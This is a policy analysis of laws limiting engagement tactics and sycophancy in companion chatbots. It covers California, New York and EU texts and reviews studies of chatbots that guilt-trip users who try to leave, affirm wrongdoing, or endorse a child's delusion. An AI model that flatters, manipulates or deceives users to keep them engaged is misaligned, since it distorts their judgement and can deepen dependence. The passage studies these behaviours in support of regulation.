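### The engagement clause California dropped

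California nearly adopted a much broader limit for companion chatbots. The April 2025 version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". *Companion chatbots* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, described this as an attempt to address the interactions' addictive nature. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it, arguing that other digital products had long used such "variable rewards" to increase engagement, to the detriment of mental health.

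The clause on rewards limited a specific feature, while the clause on engagement was far wider because it did not mention harm, manipulation or the user's age. It would have covered a chatbot that helped someone learn Spanish and suggested practising every day, since that encourages increased usage. Yet it could also have missed engagement optimization, because it governed the chatbot's behaviour, not its training. An operator could have trained a chatbot to increase retention and argued that it complied as long as it never urged anyone to stay.

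Both clauses were still in the July 3, 2025 version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in *Companion chatbots* (2025) for a July 8 hearing. The committee summarized them as covering "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", a narrower and more defensible rule than the bill's. Neither clause appears in the final law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13.

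Both analyses were written before the engagement clause was removed, so they cannot explain the removal, but they record two objections that may have contributed. Trade groups including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, and the Senate committee noted that a ban on encouraging engagement raised free-speech issues. Between July and October, legislators also dropped mandatory audits and limited the three-hourly reminders, originally meant for all users, to those an operator knows are minors. They therefore probably removed the engagement clause as part of a wider effort to reduce the bill's requirements.

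### The narrower clauses that passed

Several later state laws also limit rewards, but only for minors. Tobey and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 state laws on AI companions add protections for minors, which generally include "reasonable measures" against manipulative engagement techniques such as offering points or rewards.

Such clauses suit apps with badges, streaks or virtual coins better than apps where the conversation itself is the reward. A companion that is distant for three days and affectionate on the fourth gives an unpredictable reward without awarding points. A state could argue that affection counts as a reward, but a court might well disagree if the statute refers to "points or similar rewards". If the statute also requires an intent to increase engagement, the state would again have to prove purpose from the company's records.

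Colorado requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" when the user is a minor. The same clause covers responses that simulate isolation from real-world support. It applies to responses, such as a companion's claim that it cannot cope without the user, although the word "optimizing" suggests an interest in how companies build their chatbots. In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules that would take into account how well a company's safeguards work and whether the company tests, monitors and fixes them, which would make it harder to rely on a written policy alone.

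Connecticut instead forbids companies from offering an AI companion to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of specified harmful interactions. The state could therefore act before a child is harmed. However, a company's own tests could become the best evidence against it, which gives companies a reason not to test unless the law requires it.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is the only one of these laws that refers directly to outputs that optimize engagement. Clause (k) lists as unsafe any feature that can "generate outputs that optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". From January 1, 2027, an operator may not provide such a feature to minors, or to anyone whose age it has not checked by an approved method.

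The attorney general would have to show that a particular output optimized engagement and overrode a guardrail. If a company has set its companion to stop role-play and give a crisis number when a user mentions self-harm, but the companion continues the story to keep a teenager talking, clause (k) probably applies. If the companion keeps a 14-year-old up until three in the morning with repeated cliffhangers, and the company has no guardrail against late-night use, the clause probably doesn't apply. Because the test refers to the companion's own guardrails, a company with fewer guardrails has fewer ways to violate the clause.

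It is also odd to describe a single output as optimizing engagement, because companies optimize over many outputs, through training or by choosing which version to release. Under clause (k), the attorney general has to infer that process from its results.

Other clauses in S9051B may restrict engagement tactics more effectively. One covers "emotional appeals", which would include most attempts to make a user feel guilty about leaving. Others cover unprompted questions about a user's emotions and encouragement to self-isolate. The attorney general can cover more features by regulation, but only ones that simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or that deceive minors, which might exclude a cliffhanger in a homework tutor.

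The EU's latest proposals combine limits on features with limits on effects. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Under Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act, providers of companions and general chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are very small, monitor them afterwards. Roeingh observes that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, even though training can produce the agreeable, human-like responses that make a chatbot feel like a friend.

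The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would ban manipulative online interfaces for every business that deals with consumers, so it could apply to a private companion app that the DSA does not cover. The Commission could extend the act's blacklist of deceptive designs without a new law. That would help with the main weakness of feature limits, which is that companies can replace a banned technique faster than legislators can list the new one.

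*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the act would also give consumers an off switch for addictive features. A switch works for autoplay or notifications because they are separate pieces of software, but it doesn't work for a habit trained into the model, such as always asking one more question. Both acts are still proposals, and the European Parliament and the member states may change them.

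### How companions respond to goodbyes

The best evidence about a specific engagement tactic concerns what AI companions write when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so the users who say goodbye tend to be the most engaged.

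The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye, and the researchers classified the reply. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the replies were manipulative. These replies used six tactics, including guilt ("You're leaving already?") and appeals to curiosity, such as an offer to show the user a selfie, after only a few minutes of conversation. One of the six apps, a wellness service called Flourish owned by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so a companion can evidently work without them.

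De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative replies to goodbyes in experiments with 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective tactic increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the baseline was probably low, since most people who get an ordinary goodbye leave. The researchers traced the increase to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Some people stayed to argue with the chatbot about whether they could go, much as people on X reply to posts they dislike. A company would therefore be wrong to count those extra messages as a sign of satisfaction.

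In the last experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, criticize it to others and consider the company legally liable. Needy or coercive language drew the worst reactions. Companies therefore have some commercial reason to avoid such language, but less reason to avoid subtler messages such as "before you go, there's something I want to tell you".

A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is a good target for a feature limit because the user has said they want to leave. A regulator could send an app a thousand goodbyes and count the manipulative replies. A company could pass that test by training its chatbot to say goodbye politely but raise an intriguing subject two messages earlier. The regulator would therefore also have to vary the script and examine how conversations end in ordinary use.

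### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

Effect limits require evidence that a design makes people dependent, which is harder to collect than replies to a goodbye. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions and sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. They compared the harms people described with six signs of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and damage to other parts of life.

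| Role | Sign of addiction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic partner | Using the companion to manage one's mood | 38% |
| Romantic partner | Strong attachment | 15% |
| Coach | Disruption to relationships or personal goals | 25% |
| Guardian | Disruption to relationships or personal goals | 19% |

Chatbots playing coaches or guardians were more often associated with disruption than those playing romantic partners, even though users also credited the coaches and guardians with practical help. A law that restricted only simulated romance would miss these cases. The figures do not measure how common addiction is, because people who post about a companion are not typical users, and for the Character.AI community the researchers analysed only posts with many upvotes. They also inferred signs of addiction from the posts and did not diagnose anyone.

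Randomized trials give better evidence about causes, but their results are mixed. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier research that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. In one of those studies, participants chatted with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

In a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot did not significantly change people's social health or relationships on average, but those who saw it as more human-like reported a greater effect on their social lives.

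*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI, reports the largest of these trials, which followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice at first seemed to protect people against both loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

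In that trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This result is the most useful to a regulator but the weakest evidence of cause, because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, and lonely people may have chatted more. None of the trials supports a general claim that chatbots make people lonely, and none lasted long enough to rule out dependence that takes months to develop. An average effect near zero could also hide serious harm to a few users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

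### Telling a useful tool from a compulsive one

The main objection to limits on engagement is that people also return to a tool because it is useful. A programmer who opens an assistant 40 times a day may be solving 40 problems. A law that treated every rise in usage as suspect would penalize companies for improving their products. Companies also cannot reasonably promise to be indifferent to whether their customers come back.

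This objection is strong against a flat ban on pursuing engagement, but weaker against a rule that makes companies find out why people return. Cooper and Arnao propose asking users, through surveys or settings where people state their preferences, and they regard regret and loss of self-control as signs that a system is not serving its users. The timing of the question matters for a chatbot, because someone may be delighted at the end of a flattering conversation and realize a week later that the advice was bad.

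A delayed survey can help. For example, a company could randomly assign 1,000 people to its old chatbot and another 1,000 to a new version. After three months, it could ask those still using the chatbot whether they are glad of the time they spent on it.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Still using it | 500 | 600 |
| Glad of the time spent | 400 | 420 |
| Not glad | 100 | 180 |

Retention has risen by a fifth, or by 100 users, but the new version has only 20 more satisfied users than the old one and 80 more who wish they had spent their time differently. If 90 of the additional 100 users had been satisfied, the company could fairly argue that people were returning because the product was better.

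The survey leaves out people who stopped using the chatbot, some because they were unhappy and others because they no longer needed it, so the company should survey them too. A person who depends heavily on a companion may sincerely report being glad of every hour spent with it. Questions about sleep, time with friends and failed attempts to cut down would catch some of those cases. A company could also choose a question that nearly everyone answers "yes" to, which is a reason for a regulator or an independent body to set the wording.

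Companies can also measure whether users complete their tasks, which in some cases suits assistants better than surveys do. If someone asks for help with code, the company can check whether the code runs. Conversation length is no substitute, because a short chat may mean that the user got an answer or gave up. Users' own reports can also be wrong, as with the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues observed. But task completion is of little use for judging companions, since people use them to talk.

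Holdout groups can help show whether changes to a chatbot affect its users. If the company assigns people to the holdout group at random, the proportions of lonely and sociable people will be similar inside and outside the group. A difference that appears after a year would then be due to the changes and not to the kind of person who chats a lot. Comparisons of heavy and light users lack this evidence. Cooper and Arnao would require independent audits of the published results.

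Withholding a safety feature from such a group can be dangerous, as a case at TikTok shows. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old, took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review described by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, he had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A holdout rule for chatbots should therefore require companies to give safety fixes to everyone at once. That would make the comparison between groups less clean, but companies could still test changes to tone, memory or notifications.

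With these measures, a purpose limit could bar companies from training on retention or using it to choose releases unless delayed surveys and a holdout comparison showed that users were no worse off. The limit would not have to ban companies from wanting users to return. A company could still manipulate the measurements, but it would have to falsify or distort several of them instead of renaming one goal.

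### Advertising and subscriptions

How a company earns money affects which kind of engagement it wants. A company that funds its chatbot through advertising earns more when people send more messages, because each message is another chance to show an ad. A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from another hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing power, so it needs customers to renew.

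Subscriptions therefore reduce a company's incentive to prolong conversations but not its incentive to make users attached. In Chai Research's tests, favouring replies that users did not ask to redo raised retention far more than it raised conversation length, which suggests how this incentive could influence training. That result would be worth more to a subscription business than to one that sells ads by the message.

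Many companion apps combine several sources of income. Of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied, three carried ads and all except Flourish sold premium add-ons. Add-ons give companies an incentive to sell at emotional moments, for instance by charging for a photo just after the companion has mentioned it. The researchers also note that companion apps tend to lose many users over time. A company that expects a customer to leave within two months has more reason to earn what it can now, even at the risk of resentment later.

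ChatGPT is now also funded by both subscriptions and ads. The same model may serve subscribers and people who see ads, so commercial pressure tied to one group can shape the answers given to both. With subscribers, the company has the most to gain from preventing cancellations. The Digital Fairness Act's proposed off switch would cover subscriptions, but a companion that responds to a cancellation with "I thought we were friends" could undermine it even if the button is easy to find.

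## Limits on sycophancy

The rules for feeds contain no direct precedent for a limit on sycophancy. A feed may fill up with posts that match a user's opinions, but other people wrote those posts, and the law regulates how the platform selects and orders them. When a chatbot tells a woman she was right to stop speaking to her sister, the company's own product generates that judgement. A limit on sycophancy would regulate what the product tells users and how, which none of the DSA's articles on recommender systems covers.

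Search engines offer a closer comparison. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research showing that people who suspect caffeine is bad for them often search for its health risks instead of its health effects in general. The results then support their suspicion. A search engine could respond by adding other pages, but a chatbot has no existing set of answers to broaden, because it writes each one in reply to the user's own words.

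### Effects on people's judgement

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). Cheng and colleagues studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether models agree with false claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model can be socially sycophantic even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you".

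The researchers sent 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Among the answers that took a side, they calculated the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Endorsement by people | Endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
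| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | No figure given | 47% |

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the study's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied the figure to deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour alone, but it also covers ordinary advice.

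In one exchange described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted Reddit reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing.

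| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points | −1.34 points |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points | −1.04 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points | −0.49 points |

The figures compare people who got flattering replies with those who got non-flattering ones. Neither the warmth of the reply nor its label changed the effect on these two ratings. The label result fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that an AI notice did little to reduce persuasion. The warmth result suggests that making a chatbot sound colder would not solve the problem, and that a chatbot can be kind while telling people they are wrong.

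Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of its answers 9% higher. This helps explain why training on user ratings can encourage flattery. They also found that flattering answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why participants felt less need to apologize.

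This is strong evidence that one conversation can change how people see a dispute, but it has limits. In the imagined disputes, the comparison group read that they were in the wrong, so criticism rather than flattery may explain part of the gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by using a neutral chatbot for comparison and, in two of its studies, adding one that challenges the user. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions just after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologized. Their participants also averaged 38 years old, whereas the new state laws on flattery protect minors.

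### How confirmation misleads a rational reader

Batista and Griffiths show that sycophancy can mislead even someone with no wish to hear agreement. In their model, a user has seen some data, d0, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d0). The user tells the chatbot one explanation, h*, and the chatbot supplies a new example, d1. The user then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

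p(h | d0, d1) is proportional to p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0)

If the chatbot draws its examples from the real world, the user's beliefs move towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws them from p(d | h*), the distribution expected if the user's hypothesis h* were true. The user doesn't know this and treats the examples as independent evidence.

Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and considers two rules equally likely: "even numbers rising by two", which 10 sequences fit, and "any even numbers", which 100 fit. The broad rule is correct. The user suggests the narrow one, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as an example. That sequence has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so the user's belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. If the chatbot instead picked at random from the 100 sequences,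 its first example would have a 90% chance of disproving the narrow rule.

Batista and Griffiths prove that one round with the sycophantic chatbot does not change beliefs when averaged over many users. In the example, half the users suggest the narrow rule, and their belief in it rises to 91%. The other half suggest the broad rule and get a random even sequence, which disproves the narrow rule nine times in ten and otherwise raises belief in it to 91%. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%, no closer to the truth, even though individual users have become much more certain.

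The researchers tested this on 557 people, who had three rounds to work out that the rule was "all three numbers must be even". All of them used GPT-5.1, with instructions that varied by group.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
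| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random examples did not find the rule either, but they became far less sure of their wrong answers. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking but given no instructions about examples, 11.8% found the rule. Praise alone therefore did no more harm than the default chatbot's choice of examples.

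The task was abstract, had no stakes and took about five minutes, so the results may not carry over to political or personal beliefs. Also, 16.1% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming examples. But the mechanism doesn't depend on vanity or emotion, and a law that restricted only compliments would not address it.

### The wording in New York and California

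Clause (d) of New York's S9051B lists as unsafe any feature that can generate outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The final text defines neither word. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), the January version of the bill, covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". Under that wording, the attorney general would have needed a case such as a chatbot praising a child's crash diet. Legislators dropped the reference to safety in the first amended version, so the final clause can also apply to harmless flattery.

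A company could still argue that a single compliment doesn't violate the law, because the statute prohibits "design features" that generate such outputs, not the outputs themselves. It is also unclear whether a behavior that emerged from training without anyone intending it counts as a design feature. If it doesn't, the clause would not cover much of the sycophancy that researchers have measured.

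California tried a more precise approach in the June 25, 2026 version of SB 1119, which defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It required operators to prevent only "excessively sycophantic" responses, meaning those likely to interfere substantially with the user's autonomy or ability to make choices.

This definition linked flattery to engagement. It covered effects as well as purposes, so a prosecutor would not have needed a memo admitting that engagement was the goal. But it would have missed sycophancy with other causes, such as annotators who prefer agreement or automated graders that reward a supportive tone. A company that trained on thumbs-up ratings could have argued that it was optimizing for approval, not engagement, and Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows that approval and engagement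 can move in different directions.

Adam's Law, as signed by the governor, no longer contains the word "sycophantic" or its definition. From July 1, 2027, operators that let children use a companion chatbot must instead take "reasonable measures" to stop it from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The law keeps the test of impaired autonomy only in its definition of "dark pattern", a term it applies to the design of safety settings and similar features.

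LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists later amendments on August 17 and 28, so legislators must have replaced the wording then. In the California State Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*, the bill's authors include excessive praise or flattery among the harmful outputs and mention months of negotiation, but do not explain the change.

The new wording is easier to understand, and prosecutors no longer have to prove a link to engagement. But it covers praise and not agreement. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, a chatbot could mislead people by offering 8-10-12 without praising them. A chatbot that tells a teenager she need not apologize to a friend endorses her conduct without necessarily praising her. New York's word "sycophancy" probably covers both cases, but it is much vaguer.

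### Five hard cases

The table shows how each version would apply to a conversation with a 14-year-old. It covers only the wording on flattery and sycophancy, and the entries for New York are predictions because no court has interpreted the clause.

| Case | S9051B, clause (d) | SB 1119, June version | Adam's Law, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a good essay | Probably allowed if accurate | Allowed | Allowed |
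| Comfort after a bereavement | Probably allowed | Allowed unless it undermines the child's choices | Allowed |
| Agreement with a correct opinion | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Support for a delusion | Probably prohibited | Operator must prevent it if engagement is the primary purpose or effect | Covered only if it includes excessive praise |
| A role-play in which the child asks for flattery | Unclear, possibly prohibited | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

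Flattery ordinarily means insincere or exaggerated praise, so a chatbot that tells a child her essay has a clear argument is not flattering her if the argument is clear. But a company cannot check every compliment against the essay, so it may find it safer to have the chatbot describe the essay without praising it. A child who has written something good would then get less encouragement than she deserves. California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" is better because it lets praise vary with the quality of the work.

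After a death in the family, a chatbot might tell a child that anger is a normal part of grief. That validates a feeling without endorsing a mistaken belief, and none of the three texts clearly prohibits it. But if the chatbot mentions the death the next day, it may break a separate New York rule against using personal information more than 12 hours old. In California, telling the child "you can always come to me when you're sad" might fall under a separate clause on encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support.

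In principle, agreeing with a correct opinion is not sycophancy, because sycophancy sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests. But a regulator who counted how often a chatbot agreed would penalize correct agreement too. The regulator would need to count only inappropriate agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

Suppose the child believes that a television presenter is sending her secret messages, and the chatbot agrees and helps her look for more. This is the most dangerous of the five cases, and the final California clause on flattery handles it worst, because the chatbot can endorse her delusion without flattering her. The June definition also fit this case poorly, because it covered "preferences or desires" and a delusion is a belief. A prosecutor would also have had to show that engagement was the primary purpose or effect. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research by Moore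 and colleagues which found that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is a correlation, and people with strong delusions may talk for longer anyway.

Other parts of Adam's Law could still apply to the delusion. Operators must assess the risk of severe psychological harm before release and take reasonable steps to reduce it. They must also take reasonable measures so that a chatbot does not discourage a child from raising health concerns with an adult.

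In the last case, a child plays a king and asks the chatbot to be a fawning courtier. The context calls for flattery, so California's final wording probably allows it. New York's clause has no exception for flattery a user requests. A company could argue that the courtier flatters the king and not the child, but another clause restricts outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a human character, real or fictional. Batista and Griffiths note that in creative work, following the user's lead is often right for a chatbot.

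### The dispute over vagueness

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, opposed New York's bill in its June 4 letter, *S 9051/A 10379* (2026). It argued that companies could not tell in advance whether an output met criteria such as prioritizing flattery over safety. It also predicted that the bill would push minors towards unregulated companions abroad and discourage useful products, including adaptive tutors and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils.

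CCIA's letter quoted the narrower wording from January. The final clause also leaves "flattery" and "sycophancy" undefined, and companies can no longer argue in their defence that the flattery put nobody at risk. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the law than to the January wording. The Business Council added that an earlier version imposed strict liability (liability without proof of intent) on conduct that deceived nobody. The final prohibition does not require proof of intent either.

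Criticism also came from outside industry. Levy reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, found several of the law's categories broadly worded or undefined. She said this raised questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" and could complicate enforcement.

The sponsors answered mainly by pointing to the harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Assemblymember Alex Bores acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups but said lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* stressed that Gonzalez had worked with the attorney general's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media and drawn on current research. The Tech Oversight Project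 (2026), which supported the bill, urged the governor to sign it as passed and noted that the industry had not written it.

These replies explain why the sponsors wanted a law, but a company can't use them to determine which compliments are legal. The attorney general could settle that by issuing rules, which the statute allows. A rule could define flattery as praise not justified by the quality of the work, and sycophancy as agreement not supported by accuracy or the child's safety, and give examples of both.

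The bill's history might also persuade a court to read the clause narrowly. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users neglect them, to make the users feel guilty and keep talking. Complimenting a user on a well-written paragraph is very different from that behavior.

California's final clause is vague in a different way, because people will disagree in good faith about when praise is "disproportionate". But the law requires only reasonable measures, so a company that tested its chatbot, fixed the problems it found and kept records would have a defence even if the chatbot still gave an excessive compliment.

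### How researchers measure sycophancy

Researchers have measured several kinds of behaviour under the name "sycophancy". According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, these include agreement with false claims, endorsement of users' conduct in personal conflicts, support for users' political views, and failure to question how a user describes a situation. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

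One common method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the view the user expresses. Batista and Griffiths give the example of asking whether films are getting longer and then whether they are getting shorter, since a sycophantic chatbot tends to say yes to both. For a given claim, the result is:

shift = P(model endorses the claim | user favours it) − P(model endorses the claim | user opposes it)

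Suppose a chatbot calls a business plan sound in 80% of its answers when the user likes the plan, and in 50% when the user doubts it. The shift is 30 percentage points. If the chatbot says in 99% of its answers that the Earth orbits the Sun, whatever the user thinks, the shift is zero. The method therefore doesn't penalize agreement with correct opinions.

But a chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant, whoever is asking, also has a shift of zero. To detect this flattery, researchers need a standard for the right answer, such as expert grades or ordinary people's judgements. Cheng and colleagues used human replies, mostly top-voted answers on Reddit and advice from professional columnists. They acknowledge that these replies probably reflect American norms, so a chatbot that differs from them is not necessarily wrong.

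A third method checks whether a model changes its answer when the user disagrees, as Sharma and colleagues did by asking "Are you sure?" The table collects results from all these methods. The figures from Fanous and from Wang come from Batista and Griffiths' review of earlier work, and *When the market asks no price* reports the result from ELEPHANT, a set of tests for social sycophancy.

| Test | Result |
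|---|---|
| Endorses the conduct of people whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong (Cheng and colleagues) | 51% of cases |
| Affirms whichever side of a moral conflict the user presents (ELEPHANT) | 48% of cases |
| Goes along with a wrong answer after the user says they believe it (Wang and colleagues, seven model families) | 63.7% on average, from 46.6% to 95.1% |
| Switches from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user disagrees (Fanous and colleagues) | 14.7% of cases |

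The rows are not comparable because their questions and models differ. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, even the least sycophantic model endorsed users' conduct far more often than people did.

These scores are also out of date. Cheng and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4o period, and Batista and Griffiths tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The scores don't measure sycophancy in GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Some developers publish sycophancy results in system cards, but if each company chooses its own prompts and scoring, readers can't use them to rank models. A regulator could fix this by requiring every company to run the same test on each new version.

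### When training overcorrects

A developer can reduce sycophancy scores by making a chatbot disagree more often, whether or not the user is right. Suppose users state 100 opinions, of which 80 are correct. A chatbot that always agrees makes 20 mistakes. If the developer trains it to disagree at random half the time, it agrees with only 10 wrong opinions but disputes 40 correct ones. The sycophancy score halves, but total mistakes rise from 20 to 50.

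A test based only on people who were in the wrong would not detect a chatbot that blames people too readily. On the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used, a chatbot that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. A fair test would add posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the right, and count how often the chatbot blamed them.

A chatbot that contradicts users still lets their opinions determine its answers, and Batista and Griffiths's experiment also shows that this is a poor substitute for independence. When the chatbot chose examples to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% of the people found the rule, about half the share among those who saw random examples.

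A company worried about New York's clause might also overcorrect by removing warmth along with flattery, although Cheng and colleagues found that warmth made no difference to the harm they measured. The protests over GPT-5's cooler tone in 2025 suggest that many users would resent the change. For a grieving child, a chatbot that avoids every kind word could be worse than one that sometimes praises too much.

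### Banning outputs or requiring tests

New York's approach, a ban on features that produce certain outputs, has the advantage of working whatever the cause. An investigator who saves a conversation in which a chatbot flatters a child doesn't need to know whether the flattery came from user ratings, a stored profile or an early stage of training, because the company has to find the cause.

A chatbot's answers vary at random, and no known training method eliminates flattery completely. If a chatbot sends minors a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is flattering, that makes 100 flattering replies daily. The law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation but does not specify whether each reply counts as a violation. A company could still face legal action after cutting flattery by 99%, while one that had made no effort could escape it if nobody complained.

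A duty to test would instead focus on how often an assistant flatters users. Before each release, a company would run paired prompts and compare the answers with human or expert judgements. The tests would include cases where the user is right, long conversations and stored profiles. A rise in flattery from 6% to 9% could easily be due to chance with 100 test conversations per version, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with 1,000. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged AI companies to test for harmful sycophancy before release.

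Adam's Law imposes part of such a duty. Companies must assess risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and describe how they evaluated those risks. The assessment covers harms such as severe psychological harm, but the law does not prescribe a test for sycophancy. A company could test thoroughly for self-harm content without measuring how often its chatbot endorses a child's mistakes. An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 would require a new assessment only if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance, and a company might argue that a change of tone does not.

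Neither state requires a company to change its reward after a poor test result. A California operator could rely on standing instructions or a filter that removes effusive sentences. These measures are quick, but they leave the trained tendency in place, and a filter that looks for compliments would miss answers that agree with the user without praise. If user ratings are causing the flattery, the company can lower their weight, or remove them and retrain the model.

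A law that always required a change to the reward would also be a mistake, because the flattery might come from the memory feature instead. A better law would require a company that fails a test to find the cause, correct it and test again before release. The company would have to keep records of its reward signals and their weights, so that a regulator could check whether it had corrected the cause or only hidden the flattery.

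Companies could train their models to pass a published test, so a regulator would need to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. Testing also does little for a child whose delusion a chatbot is already encouraging. Encouraging a delusion is dangerous enough to justify a specific prohibition, even if a company's average scores are good, and legislators can define this conduct more precisely than flattery.

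## Protections for minors

Most state limits on flattery and engagement techniques apply only to minors, so they work only if a company knows, or assumes, that a user is a child. California and New York took many of their methods for deciding when to treat a user as a minor from their 2024 laws on addictive feeds. They also added rules for behavior that feeds don't exhibit, such as telling a child "I love you" or bringing up what she confided the night before.

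| Protection | On feeds | On chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance (verifying or estimating whether a user is a minor) | Both states' feed laws require it | Both new chatbot laws borrow standards from the feed laws |
| Notifications | Restricted at night | California: off at all hours by default |
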